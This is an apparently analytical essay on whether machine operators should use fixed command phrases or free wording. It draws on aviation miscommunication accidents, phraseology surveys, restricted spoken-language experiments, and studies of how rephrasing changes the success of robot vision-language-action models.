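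At 17:45:14 the tower controller told the Coast Guard crew, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is the place beside a runway where aircraft wait. The first officer correctly read back, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you." The captain repeated "Number one" and "C5" in the cockpit, then called for the checklist that Coast Guard crews carry out after they receive permission to enter a runway. The aircraft crossed the holding-point line at 17:46:13 and stopped on the centreline. About 40 seconds later, the Airbus hit it from behind.

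The controller had meant that the Coast Guard aircraft would be the first to take off after the Airbus landed. Controllers at Haneda number landing and departing aircraft in separate sequences, so a crew can be "number one" while another aircraft is about to land in front of them. Japan's manual for controllers had a standard phrase for telling pilots their landing order but none for their take-off order. The manual gave "taxi to holding point" as the standard wording for an aircraft that could not enter the runway immediately.

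The captain told investigators that the tower had said "line up and wait", the standard instruction to enter a runway, and remembered a take-off clearance too, but the recordings contain neither. The captain had reasons to expect both. The aircraft was carrying earthquake relief supplies, and the captain assumed that controllers had given it priority because of them. That seemed to explain why they had sent it to a nearer runway entrance than the aircraft ahead. The crew were late and wanted to get home that night. They had called the tower 14 seconds after the controller cleared the Airbus to land, so they probably did not know it was coming.

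The Japan Transport Safety Board has not established how much the phrase "number one" contributed to the crew's misunderstanding. It is one of nine possible reasons the board listed. The board's second interim report (2025) added others, including the captain's fatigue and not having flown that type of aircraft in the previous 30 days. The Coast Guard's base at Haneda also had no rule against non-essential conversation at critical moments. As the aircraft entered the runway, the base was radioing the crew about borrowing a power vehicle at another airport.

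The board is also examining why the first officer read back an instruction to stop at the holding point and then carried out the checklist for entering the runway. The readback could not reveal the misunderstanding, but a back-brief such as "entering the runway at C5" would have given the controller a chance to stop the crew.

The tower missed other chances. Seven seconds after the aircraft crossed the line, a monitoring system turned the runway yellow on the controllers' screens for 68 seconds, but no alarm sounded and the tower controller didn't notice the warning. Controllers had come to distrust the system because it often gave warnings when there was no conflict, and the tower had no rules or training for responding to it.

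About 15 seconds before the collision, a controller in the radar unit saw on a screen that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be on the runway, and asked the tower what was happening with the Airbus. The tower controller could see the Airbus approaching normally and did not understand the question. A fixed phrase meaning "runway occupied" might have made the problem clear, though little time was left to act.

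After the accident, Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, stopped controllers from telling crews their take-off order. According to MLIT's table of progress on safety measures, controllers resumed the practice on 8 August 2024, after the ministry had told them and pilots what to watch out for. The ministry added a sound to the runway warning that October. It is installing lights that warn crews of an occupied runway independently of what the controller says, and expects the first ones at Haneda to be working from about March 2028. In a paper for a regional aviation conference, *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), Japan reported that it had revised its handbook on radio communication and made teamwork training compulsory for pilots. The board was still investigating the accident at that time.

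A parser in place of the Coast Guard crew might have rejected the whole message because of "number one", and the controller would have spent a few seconds repeating the instruction without it. If the designers had listed "number one" as information that never causes movement, the parser would have accepted the message. Either way, the aircraft would have stopped at C5, because the parser would have needed another command to go further. A language model could have inferred, as the captain did, that it had priority, based on the relief mission, the nearer entrance and the words "number one". But both kinds of software can store the instructions they receive. An interlock could have searched that record for permission to enter the runway and kept the aircraft behind the line when it found none.

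### A term the listener did not know

On 16 December 2012 the vacuum pump failed on a small Piper aircraft flying through cloud from Summerville, South Carolina, to Fayetteville, North Carolina. The pump powered the gyroscopic instruments, which show a pilot who can't see the horizon whether the wings are level. In Wynne and Emery's account, the pilot told the controller that the aircraft was "no gyro" and asked for an airport with better visibility. The controller did not understand what this implied and directed the pilot to make another instrument approach. The aircraft crashed near Parkton, North Carolina, killing the pilot.

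The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put less weight on the phrase. Radar had shown the aircraft weaving on its approach before the pilot reported the problem, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The controllers' manual requires them to get certain information from a pilot in an emergency. The investigators thought that if the controllers had done so, they would probably have guided the pilot to an airport with clear weather and an uneventful landing. The finding of probable cause, reprinted by General Aviation News (2014), begins with the pilot's loss of control and then lists as contributing factors the failed pump, the controllers' inadequate help and their inadequate refresher training in recognising emergencies.

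"No gyro" refers to a standard US procedure, the no-gyro approach, in which controllers watch the aircraft on radar and tell the pilot when to start and stop each turn. The term's fixed meaning did not help a pilot whose controller failed to connect it with the procedure. This is especially likely with rare phrases, because people seldom get to practise them.

If its designers had listed the rare phrase NO GYRO, a machine in the controller's place would have recognized it every time, and could have asked the required questions and offered the nearest airport with clear weather. If they had left the phrase out, a parser would have rejected the message. That could have been as deadly as the misunderstanding, because the pilot would have had to find other words while struggling to keep the aircraft level.

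A language model has an advantage here because its training data probably included "no gyro" in manuals and accident reports, and it could also interpret a pilot who said "I can't tell which way up I am." It might still miss what the words implied, as the controller apparently did. Designers can reduce that risk by building in a fixed set of emergency questions that any sign of trouble triggers, whether or not the model recognises the term.

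### An emergency in ordinary words

Avianca Flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel on its way into New York's Kennedy airport on 25 January 1990 and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Controllers had kept the aircraft circling in bad weather for well over an hour. The first officer had told them that the flight needed "priority", could wait only about five more minutes and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, its backup airport.

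After the crew's first attempt to land failed, the captain asked the first officer to tell the controllers they had an emergency. Instead, the first officer acknowledged a new heading and added, "We're running out of fuel." A controller later asked whether the aircraft had enough fuel for the route back to the airport, and the first officer answered, "I guess so." The crew never said "emergency" or "Mayday" to the controllers. Either word would have made clear that the aircraft had to land ahead of the others.

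The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to communicate the emergency. It also listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. US emergency services later adopted plain language to address their communication problems, but aviation added fixed phrases. A crew now declares MINIMUM FUEL when any further delay could cut into the reserve they must land with, and MAYDAY FUEL when they expect to land with less than that reserve.

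The accident shows that when a few words trigger special treatment, listeners may treat everything else as routine. All aircraft are low on fuel at the end of a long flight, so the controller could not tell from "running out" how many minutes were left. The crew could have given the number, and a machine could avoid the problem by sending its fuel level automatically.

If a parser had received "We're running out of fuel" and ignored it, that would have been no better than the controller's response. A bare "invalid message" would have wasted time. But if the parser had returned "Are you declaring an emergency?", the first officer could have resolved the ambiguity with one word. A language model could generate the same question, and would be more likely to recognise other ways of describing the problem.

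At Tenerife and Haneda, crews acted on permission they did not have, and rejecting the message would have caused a short delay. In the other two accidents, controllers did not realize how serious a call for help was, and rejecting the call could have led to deaths. This suggests that designers should treat commands and reports of danger differently. A machine could require exact wording before making a dangerous movement, but accept a report of trouble in any words and respond by asking a question or alerting a person. This would raise some false alarms, and if there were too many, people would start to ignore them, as the controllers did at Haneda.

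### Call signs, expectation and workload

Accidents are a small and unusual sample of misunderstandings. Cardosi and colleagues studied 386 reports that pilots and controllers voluntarily sent to a US safety database. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read an instruction back wrongly and the controller did not correct it. In 25%, the pilot did not read the instruction back. In most of another 18%, the controller gave the wrong instruction and did not notice the mistake when the pilot correctly repeated it.

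The most common contributing factors were similar call signs on the same frequency, pilots' expectations and high controller workload. Many errors therefore occur for reasons that have little to do with the choice of phrase. The findings don't show how often each problem occurs in normal traffic, because people usually report only errors that had consequences. Most reports also give one side's memory of the event.

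When two aircraft have similar call signs, a pilot can obey a correctly worded instruction meant for the other aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues recommended that controllers warn crews about similar call signs, and that those crews state their call signs before and after each readback. A fleet of machines listening to one voice channel would have the same problem. Sending each command digitally to one machine's address would solve most of it, whatever language the operator used.

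Expectation affects hearing because listeners combine the sound with what they think is likely. Take the pilot who read back "one six right" when the controller had said "one six left". Let $L$ and $R$ stand for "left" and "right" and $s$ for the sound that reaches the pilot. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(L\mid s)}{P(R\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid L)}{P(s\mid R)}\times\frac{P(L)}{P(R)}.$$

Suppose the sound fits "left" four times as well as "right", but the pilot expects to hear "right" nine times out of ten. On these invented numbers, the odds of "left" to "right" are $4\times\tfrac{1}{9}=\tfrac{4}{9}$. The pilot will therefore hear "right", which is the better guess, with a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. Relying on expectation also lets people understand much garbled speech, so nobody would want to train it away. But it fails when an instruction is unusual, and unusual instructions are often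 the most important.

Speech recognition software also weighs the sound against the words it expects, so it can make the same mistake. A closed list doesn't prevent this when it includes both "left" and "right". As with grammar-constrained decoding, speech software that can output only listed phrases might turn an operator's remark to a colleague into a valid command.

Workload can cause errors even if the phrases stay the same. Cardosi and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Bürki-Cohen in which the same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. Pilots read back incorrectly, or asked the controller to repeat, 5% of the instructions at 156 words a minute and 12% at 210. Busy operators may also talk faster to a machine. Software can handle fast speech if developers train it on enough examples.

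Better wording does fix some of the errors in the reports. A pilot who replies "Roger, 230" could mean a heading, an altitude or a speed, while "Climbing to 230" makes clear that the pilot means an altitude. A command format with a labelled field for each number removes the same ambiguity, and a parser can enforce the format even when the operator is tired.

### What pilots and controllers think

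The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, surveyed 2,070 pilots and 568 controllers about non-standard phrases. *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* (Said, 2011) reports that 44% of the pilots said they encountered such phrases at least once a flight, while 6% said they never did. *Putting It Into Words* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that most of the controllers said they encountered them at least once a day. These figures rely on opinions and recollections rather than counts, and people who found non-standard phrases irritating were probably more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

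When asked which practices led to misunderstandings, pilots in the survey most often cited controllers speaking the local language to local crews. At Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, for example, foreign pilots could not follow what controllers told French crews in French. Pilots use these overheard messages to work out where other aircraft are and what they will do next. The Coast Guard crew at Haneda had no such message when they entered the runway. A machine that receives only its own commands, however well worded, would also lack this information unless its designers supplied it some other way.

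The survey also offers some support for sending instructions as text. Werfelman reports that 87% of pilots had no problems with data-link messages. The complaints were mostly about free text, unfamiliar abbreviations, non-standard phrases and clearances that took effect only at a certain time or place. Apart from those conditional clearances, the problems arose largely where controllers could choose their own words.

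Official accident findings seldom mention phraseology. In the introduction, Said calls non-standard phrases a "frequent" factor in accidents and incidents, but a page later calls them an "infrequently reported" one. Under-reporting could explain part of this inconsistency, since 42% of the pilots never reported non-standard phrases to their companies and 57% reported them only when they affected safety. But if nearly half of pilots hear such phrases on every flight and accidents are extremely rare, almost all of these lapses must be harmless.

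Investigators also tend to rank wording below other causes, such as the captain's decision at Tenerife and the fuel management on the Avianca flight. But a contributing factor can still be necessary for an accident to happen, so the number of official findings that blame phraseology may understate how many accidents better wording could have prevented. The survey, on the other hand, probably overstates the danger of everyday lapses.

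## What it takes to learn a restricted language and keep to it

Pilots and controllers practise standard phrases for years, yet nearly half the pilots in IATA's survey said they encountered non-standard ones at least once a flight. A controller can overlook a harmless lapse, but a parser would reject it. The burden a command list places on operators therefore depends on how long they take to learn it and how often they depart from it afterwards.

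### What pilots and controllers have to learn

The phrases are repetitive. In *Aviation English Intelligibility*, Trippe and Pederson used 84 real controller transmissions in an experiment. About half of the material was recurring phrases, and 43% of it was numbers. Dropping the habits of ordinary speech may be harder than learning the words. Pilots leave out articles and pronouns, as in "Descent approved", and they say "climb" but never "ascend", which a listener could mistake for "descend" (both examples are from Wynne's *The Psychological Reality of ESP Processing*). The freight yard's language would be small by comparison. Its 49 terms (six verbs, 40 places and three speeds) would fit on a printed card.

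Phrases can also differ between countries. *Pilot English Language Proficiency and the Prevalence of Communication Problems* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2008) reported that US controllers said "taxi into position and hold" where the international phrase was "line up and wait". Similarly, an operator who worked with two manufacturers' vehicles might have to learn two lists of phrases, and each parser would reject commands meant for the other.

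On international flights, pilots and controllers also need ordinary English for events that the phrases don't cover. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted English requirements in 2003. Examiners rate six skills, including pronunciation and comprehension, from 1 to 6, and level 4 is the minimum for work. Kim (2026) explains in *Aviation English as a Global Lingua Franca* that people at level 4 have to retake the test every three years and those at level 5 every six.

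States took a long time to comply. ICAO set a deadline of 2008 for the requirements, then extended it to March 2011. Two months before the extended deadline, 137 of its 191 member states had still not met the requirements. A certificate also doesn't always show that its holder has the skill. In *Aviation English Research Project*, a study for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, Clark (2017) reports hearing from English teachers that some people received level 4 certificates as favours. Clark also obtained documents alleging that candidates in one country could pass after ten days of study.

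This history is more about general English than about fixed phrases. According to Trippe and Pederson, the tests usually include an interview about unusual situations in conversational English, and may not require pilots to respond to real controllers. Student pilots mostly pick up the phrases by listening to the radio while they learn to fly. A freight yard would not have to test anyone's general English, so the 137 states are a poor guide to its training costs, though a better one to how long manufacturers in many countries might take to adopt a common standard.

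### Why fluent speakers need training too

Trippe and Pederson played their 84 transmissions to 23 licensed pilots and 26 university students who were not pilots. All were native English speakers and had to repeat each transmission aloud. Both groups correctly repeated more than 95% of the words in ordinary sentences. On the radio transmissions, pilots averaged about 85% and students about 53%. The students improved from 46% to about 55% in the first half of the test, then stopped improving because nobody told them what they had got wrong, such as when one heard "heading" as "hitting".

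Pilots kept improving long after they had qualified. In the researchers' statistical model, a pilot with $h$ hours of experience flying on instruments scored higher by $1.88\ln h$ percentage points. Doubling the hours therefore went with a gain of

$$1.88\times\ln 2\approx 1.3$$

points, whether the pilot went from 50 hours to 100 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

The gap between the groups partly reflects sound quality, because the ordinary sentences were clear recordings while the transmissions were fast and full of static. Repeating words is also different from understanding them. Pilots often left out words such as "heading" that they would omit from a normal readback, which lowered their scores but didn't indicate confusion. A yard operator would mostly speak commands rather than decipher them. The result matters more for the vehicle's spoken replies, since a new operator could easily miss part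 of a short, rapid confirmation over engine noise. Showing the same words on a screen would help.

Speaking the phrases correctly also takes discipline, and native speakers have less reason to acquire it. Regulators often give them level 6 automatically, which exempts them from further tests. Clark looked for the consequences in incident reports filed by British pilots, controllers and others. Sixteen reports, or 6%, mentioned non-standard phraseology, and only four of those concerned native speakers in the UK, two involving controllers and two involving ground staff.

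People probably don't report non-standard wording reliably, so a count of four reports isn't reassuring. Clark suggests that native speakers may not notice their own lapses, or may forget them once the confusion is resolved, and concludes that nobody can tell the true extent of the problem without better data. Local expressions are especially easy to overlook. A controller at Heathrow told the crew of an Airbus A340 to "follow the greens", meaning the green lights on the taxiways, but the crew needed more information to taxi correctly.

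Wynne describes a more serious case from Chicago's O'Hare airport in 2010. A controller saw smoke coming from the brakes of a LOT Polish Airlines aircraft and told the pilot "you might want to pull into the pad". The pilot did not reply until the controller said "just stop". Wynne believes the pilot, who spoke English as a second language, did not recognise the polite suggestion as an order. The pilot may also have been busy or missed the first call. With IMO's message markers, the controller would have had to choose between INSTRUCTION and ADVICE before saying anything else.

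### How often professionals depart from the standard

In the 1990s Prinzo, a researcher at the US aviation regulator, checked nine hours of radio traffic between pilots and controllers against the official wording. The recordings came from three facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Prinzo split each transmission into "communication elements" that each did one job, such as naming the aircraft or ordering a new altitude. Koenig (1997) reports in *Excess Words, Partial Readbacks Score High in Analysis of Pilot-ATC Communication Errors* that 40% of the controllers' 6,300 elements and 59% of the pilots' 5,900 contained at least one error.

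An "error" here was any departure from the prescribed wording or delivery. "Say your speed" contains two errors, because "your" is unnecessary and "speed" should be "airspeed". Saying "uh" also counted, as did leaving "point" out of a radio frequency. Most of these errors probably confused nobody. The pilots' figure is especially hard to interpret, because the rules did not require pilots to use the controllers' phraseology.

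A parser that enforced the controllers' manual to the letter would have rejected them anyway. If each element had a 40% chance of containing a departure, independent of the others, the parser would have rejected 64% of two-element messages and 78% of three-element messages. That would make it unusable, so designers would have to let it skip hesitations and accept harmless variants, such as "speed" for "airspeed". Variants need not weaken the case for a closed list, because a second wording for the same command doesn't add any movements to test. But designers would have to check each new variant against all the others to make sure it doesn't also fit a different command.

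Accents cause a different kind of departure from the restricted language. *Study sheds light on the role of language background in miscommunication* (Dolan, 2019) summarises an analysis by Wu, Molesworth and Estival of 18 hours of radio traffic at Sydney airport. They compared 132 transmissions by pilots with foreign accents to 141 by pilots who sounded like native speakers. Both groups left out a similar number of items when they read instructions back. The pilots with foreign accents got significantly more words wrong, but not significantly more numbers. The researchers consider this encouraging for training, because there are far fewer standard words than possible numbers.

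The native-sounding pilots made no incorrect readbacks in 141 transmissions. That would not be surprising even if their true error rate were as high as 2%, so it doesn't show that native speakers never make them. The researchers also judged the pilots' backgrounds by ear.

The 2008 study by Prinzo and colleagues found a larger language effect in 50 hours of US traffic between airports. Limited English contributed to 75% of the communication problems involving aircraft from countries where English was not the main language, compared with 29% for US aircraft. Accent was often the difficulty. A fixed vocabulary does not remove an accent, but it gives speech recognition software fewer words to tell apart, which should help if developers train the software on recordings of the operators who will use it.

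Non-standard wording contributed to a near collision at Mackay Airport in Queensland, Australia, on 12 November 2025. After the airport's tower closes for the night, pilots and drivers avoid each other by announcing their movements on a shared frequency. The standard announcement begins and ends with the name of the airport. The pilot of a freight aircraft, Sharp 161, announced, "Traffic, 191 taxi runway 14 hold short of Bravo," leaving out "Mackay" and giving the wrong flight number and the wrong holding point.

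A safety car then drove onto the runway for an inspection, and the aircraft began its take-off about ten seconds later. The driver saw it coming and sped to an exit. The aircraft lifted off beside that exit about five seconds after the car left the runway.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runway incursion and near collision involving Fairchild SA227-DC, VH-HPE* (2026) attributes the poor radio calls to non-standard phraseology, rapid speech and an antenna on the underside of the aircraft. According to the report, the driver also did not keep a constant listening watch, possibly because of an iPad used for inspection forms. These factors are hard to separate. The driver's own announcement was clear and followed the format, but the pilot didn't hear it either, so good wording alone would not have prevented the incident. Nobody had to acknowledge the announcements, and neither person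 could tell that the other had missed them.

Other pilots' calls from the same aircraft were easy to understand, so the errors may have been peculiar to this pilot or this night. Among the airport's drivers, departures from procedure were more widespread. The airport required two announcements before a car entered the runway, but recordings from other dates showed that drivers commonly made only one, and this driver did not know about the second. Software in the aircraft's radio could have compared the pilot's words with the flight number and location and prompted a correction. It could also have done this on routine nights, before omissions became a habit.

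### Restricted languages for talking to machines

In the early 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a restricted spoken language called Speech Graffiti on the public. It let people look up film times by telephone, using phrases such as "Theater is the Manor" and "What are the show times?" The researchers meant the same basic pattern to work for many simple machines, so that people would only have to learn it once.

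In 2004, Tomko and Rosenfeld's *Speech Graffiti vs. Natural Language* compared a film-information system that used Speech Graffiti, a restricted language, with one that accepted ordinary questions about the same films. The 23 participants, most of them students, spent ten to fifteen minutes on a Speech Graffiti tutorial and about five minutes trying out the other system, then attempted eight tasks with each.

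| | Speech Graffiti | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Word error rate of the speech recognition | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Average time per completed task | 67.9 seconds | 71.3 seconds |
| Average turns per completed task | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Participants who preferred it | 17 | 6 |

The restricted language did not help people complete more tasks, and they had to speak about twice as often. The software misheard them less, however, and most of them liked it better. The difference in time per completed task was too small to be reliable. When the researchers ranked unfinished tasks as the slowest, the median was 81.5 seconds with Speech Graffiti and 103 seconds with ordinary questions. If a user saved those 21.5 seconds on each task, a fifteen-minute tutorial would pay for itself after

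$$\frac{15\times 60}{21.5}\approx 42$$

tasks. With the 3.4-second difference for completed tasks, it would take about 265. An operator who gave a hundred commands a day would reach either number within three days, while a passer-by never would.

Tomko and Rosenfeld, in *Speech Graffiti habitability*, report that 82% of what participants said fitted the language's grammar, but individuals ranged from 41% to 99%. Those above 80% completed an average of 6.9 of the eight tasks, and the rest averaged 3.5. All but four people improved between the first and second halves of the session. The most common mistake was asking an ordinary question, such as "when is Austin Powers playing at Showcase West?" Others used a synonym, saying "category" for "genre". About 5% of the mistakes had the right form but the wrong content, such as giving a neighbourhood's name as a theatre, and a freight yard's parser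 could catch a mismatch like that.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. A system that gets half the words wrong is easy to outperform, and Tomko and Rosenfeld acknowledged that much better speech recognition might make their language unnecessary. The software that air traffic controllers tested in Frankfurt recognised nearly nine in ten whole commands. How quickly people learn a grammar and how much they vary probably haven't changed.

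A Dutch project went further and invented a language for talking to robots. Its designers chose the words of ROILA, short for Robot Interaction Language, to be easy for speech recognition software to tell apart. The word for "I", for example, is "pito". In *ROILA*, Mubin (2011) describes how pupils at a school in Eindhoven had three lessons, did homework and took an exam. Some of them then used ROILA and English to play a game with a LEGO robot.

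Mubin, Bartneck and colleagues (2012) report in *Improving speech recognition with the Robot Interaction Language* that the software recognised ROILA more accurately than English, and that the pupils rated ROILA more highly. They estimated that learning it would be worth the effort for people who used it regularly. But English was also a foreign language for most Dutch pupils, so their accents may have made the software recognise English less accurately than it would for native speakers.

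The advantage did not last. *You just do not understand me!* (2014) describes tests of longer, grammatically richer phrases with a headset, a desktop microphone and the microphones of a humanoid robot called Nao. The project's website, ROILA (2014), reports that ROILA "was unable to outperform English". The robot's microphones performed worst, and its head movements affected them. Better microphones would have helped speakers of either language, without any lessons. ROILA is a warning against asking operators to learn a language that makes up for a technical weakness, because engineers may fix the weakness first. A command list that removes ambiguity doesn't carry the same risk, because an order that doesn't name a bay is incomplete even if the software recognizes every word.

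### Whether rejection would enforce the habit

A pilot who uses the wrong phrase on the radio usually gets what they want anyway. With a parser, nothing happens until the operator uses the right phrase, so operators seem likely to learn the language quickly. Experiments with Speech Graffiti give this idea only mixed support.

Tomko and Rosenfeld (2004) report an encouraging result in *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*. They told people to "speak simply" to what seemed to be a computer, though a hidden person was controlling it. The system accepted plain requests and rejected conversational or complicated ones. Everyone adapted well enough to complete their tasks, and their later comments showed they had kept the rule in mind. But the rule was loose enough that people could satisfy it in many ways.

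A stricter grammar was harder to enforce. *Shaping User Input in Speech Graffiti* (Tomko and Rosenfeld, 2006) compared two versions of the film system with 29 adults who had little or no programming experience. One version answered anything outside the grammar with a beep. The other also accepted many ordinary questions and repeated them in the correct form, in the hope that users would copy it, but they didn't. On average, 63.8% of what they said fitted the grammar. The researchers concluded that the example had less influence on users than the fact that they could get an answer without using the correct form. Yet people who got only a beep did no better, at 64.6%.

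Users who hear a beep know that they made a mistake but not what to say instead. Tomko and Rosenfeld therefore planned to make the corrections explicit, with replies that began "I think you meant". The freight vehicle could likewise answer "go to twelve, slowly" with "Say COLLECT or DELIVER, then BAY 12 SLOW". This reply takes longer than a beep the first time but should prevent several failed attempts.

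The delay would fall mostly on the least fluent operators. If each attempt has a chance $g$ of fitting the grammar, an operator needs $1/g$ attempts on average, and the chance of two rejections in a row is $(1-g)^2$. At the 82% Speech Graffiti's users achieved overall, an operator would need 1.2 attempts on average and have a 3% chance of two rejections in a row. The person at 41% would need 2.4 attempts and have a 35% chance of two rejections. Operators would probably do worse than this in an emergency, because someone who can't remember a phrase is likely to repeat their mistake.

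Operators under pressure would also look for ways around the list. They might choose an accepted command that only roughly matches what they want, ask a more fluent colleague to speak for them, or switch to manual control with the safeguards off. The favours Clark heard about suggest that people evade language rules when the rules hinder their work. In a log of accepted commands, the first workaround would look like perfect adherence.

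A trial could compare three versions of a simulated yard vehicle with the same 720 commands. The first would reject any other wording with a beep, and the second would reject it and display the nearest valid commands. The third would have a translation layer and display each command while carrying it out. Researchers would assign operators to the versions at random and have them work several shifts over a few weeks, because a single session can't show whether a habit lasts.

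Besides how often people used the listed wording, the researchers should record the time from the start of each task to the correct movement, every wrong movement, and every switch to manual control. They could detect workarounds by showing operators each goal as a picture, such as a trailer in a particular bay, and comparing the picture with the command given. Some tasks should involve an urgent hazard, and some operators should return after a month away, when they will have forgotten part of the list.

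The 2006 study had only about ten people in each of its three groups, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. Suppose operators' individual rates of correct wording vary with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two versions, each group needs about

$$n=15.7\times\frac{17^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, or 20 for a 15-point difference and 45 for a 10-point one. Wrong movements would be rarer and would need a larger trial.

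In the final week, everyone should use the version that accepts any wording. If operators whose wording had been rejected kept using the listed commands, a yard could be strict during training and more lenient afterwards. If they soon returned to ordinary speech, the parser would have to stay strict for as long as the yard wanted them to use the listed commands, and the yard would have to accept the delays.

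## How much the wording of an instruction changes what robots do

If a yard's vehicle did the same thing however operators phrased an order, the yard wouldn't need to train them to use listed commands. Supporters of free-form instructions expect robust models to make this possible. Researchers have tested this by giving robots the same job many times, changing only the wording, and counting the successes. Most of these tests use simulated arms and small open models, and many of the robots' success rates depend heavily on the wording.

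### "Stove" and "hot plate"

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested two open vision-language-action models, π0 and its successor π0.5. Other researchers had already fine-tuned both models (trained them further on a particular set of tasks). π0 controlled a simulated arm in jobs such as putting a carrot on a plate, and π0.5 worked on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated tabletop tasks. Watts and Cui generated many rephrasings of each task and looked for wordings that differed by one edit but had clearly different success rates. They ran each wording 72 times with π0 and 50 times with π0.5.

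| Model | Wording that worked better | Success | Wording that worked worse | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | the same without "purple" | 8% |

An operator would have trouble guessing which wordings work. "Fire up the stove" never failed, although it is the odder phrase. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's score by 44 points. Describing the eggplant as "purple" helped by 61 points in one task and hurt by 30 in another, so "always mention the colour" would be bad advice.

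These are selected examples, so they show how large the effect can be but not its usual size. For π0.5, Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of wordings, of which about 21 would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck alone. With 50 runs of each wording, luck could explain a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, but not a 98-point gap. The researchers also discarded eight sets of phrases in which the less successful wording could have referred to more than one object.

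A survey gives a better idea of the usual effect. Acquaintances of the researchers, aged 11 to 85, watched videos of 12 tasks and wrote down how they would ask a child, an adult or a robot to do each one. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of runs with their requests and 36.1% with the benchmark's own instructions. Ordinary phrasing therefore seems to have reduced its successes by about a third, though the 36.1% is rough because it rests on one sentence per task.

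### Robots that don't need the words

π0.5 had been through fine-tuning on some LIBERO tasks but not others. On the familiar tasks, it succeeded 97% of the time with the standard instructions and 47% with convoluted ones. On unfamiliar tasks the wording hardly mattered: it succeeded in 52% of runs with standard instructions, 50% with natural rephrasings and 48% with convoluted ones.

Watts and Cui suggest that the robot responds to words only where its training taught it to. On an unfamiliar task, strange wording may do little harm because the robot relies mostly on what its camera shows, not because it understands language better. Wording still had some effect on those tasks, since the best wording the researchers could find for each one raised the average success rate to 66%.

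Robots can also do well on familiar tasks without using the instruction. Zhou and colleagues found that a simulated arm carried on as usual when its instruction was "xxx". When they removed the bottle it was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle normally stood. LIBERO's tests use the same tasks and sentences as its training data, with objects in nearly the same positions, so a model can score well by memorising movements. According to Zhou and colleagues, this kind of memorisation explains much of the apparent robustness to rewording.

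To find out whether a robot needs its instruction, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave it the instruction for a different task and counted how often it did the original one anyway. If $S_{\text{right}}$ is the success rate with the right instruction and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ the rate with the wrong one, the share of success that depends on language is

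$$\frac{S_{\text{right}}-S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{right}}}.$$

For a model called OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 2% on LIBERO-Object, a group of ten tasks in which the robot puts a named item in a basket. Even when the researchers named the wrong item, the robot fetched the original one 96% of the time, because the arrangement of the scene was enough to identify the task. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene, the share was 100%.

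Other tests show the same split. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified π0 given only a generic command such as "do something" succeeded in 96.2% of runs on LIBERO-Object but 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Object and 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal with reworded instructions. A buyer who saw only the 99.0% would think the robot could cope with any wording. Before trusting such a score, a yard should check that different orders make the vehicle do different things.

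### Differences between models

The LIBERO-Para benchmark avoids much of this problem because its reworded instructions are for the LIBERO-Goal tasks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares six released models on LIBERO-Para, the standard LIBERO tasks and the reworded instructions from LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Standard instructions | LIBERO-Para | LIBERO-Plus, reworded |
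|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 75.7% | 89.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 71.3% | 86.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 70.5% | 89.1% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 51.2% | 67.0% |

The models' scores differ by at most 1.6 points on standard instructions but by up to 31 points on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Para. Wang and colleagues consider only the results for GR00T-N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM fully faithful to the test procedure, and those three still differ by up to 23 points on LIBERO-Para. A customer who compared robots by their standard scores could not tell which one handles rewording best.

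The two sets of rewordings also rank the models differently. Cosmos Policy came second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para, probably in part because LIBERO-Plus includes tasks that a robot can recognise from the scene. A manufacturer therefore can't sum up robustness to wording in a single number, and a yard would have to test a vehicle on things its own operators say.

### Where the meaning gets lost

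A model may fail on "hot plate" because it doesn't know what a hot plate is, or because it knows but moves wrongly. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, distinguished between these explanations in the model VLA-Adapter. They ran it with a standard instruction and with a paraphrase, under otherwise identical conditions. Just before the last stage of the paraphrase run, they replaced the model's internal representation of the instruction with the one from the standard run, which raised the success rate from 60% to 96%.

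Other measurements showed that the model could usually identify the task a paraphrase described. The part that produces movements had learned to respond to the representations of its training sentences, and slightly different representations caused errors. Yin and Zhang rebuilt the model so that a separate language encoder processed the instruction without the camera image. Its success rate on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% without any training on paraphrases. The same change raised π0.5's rate only from 73.6% to 75.6%.

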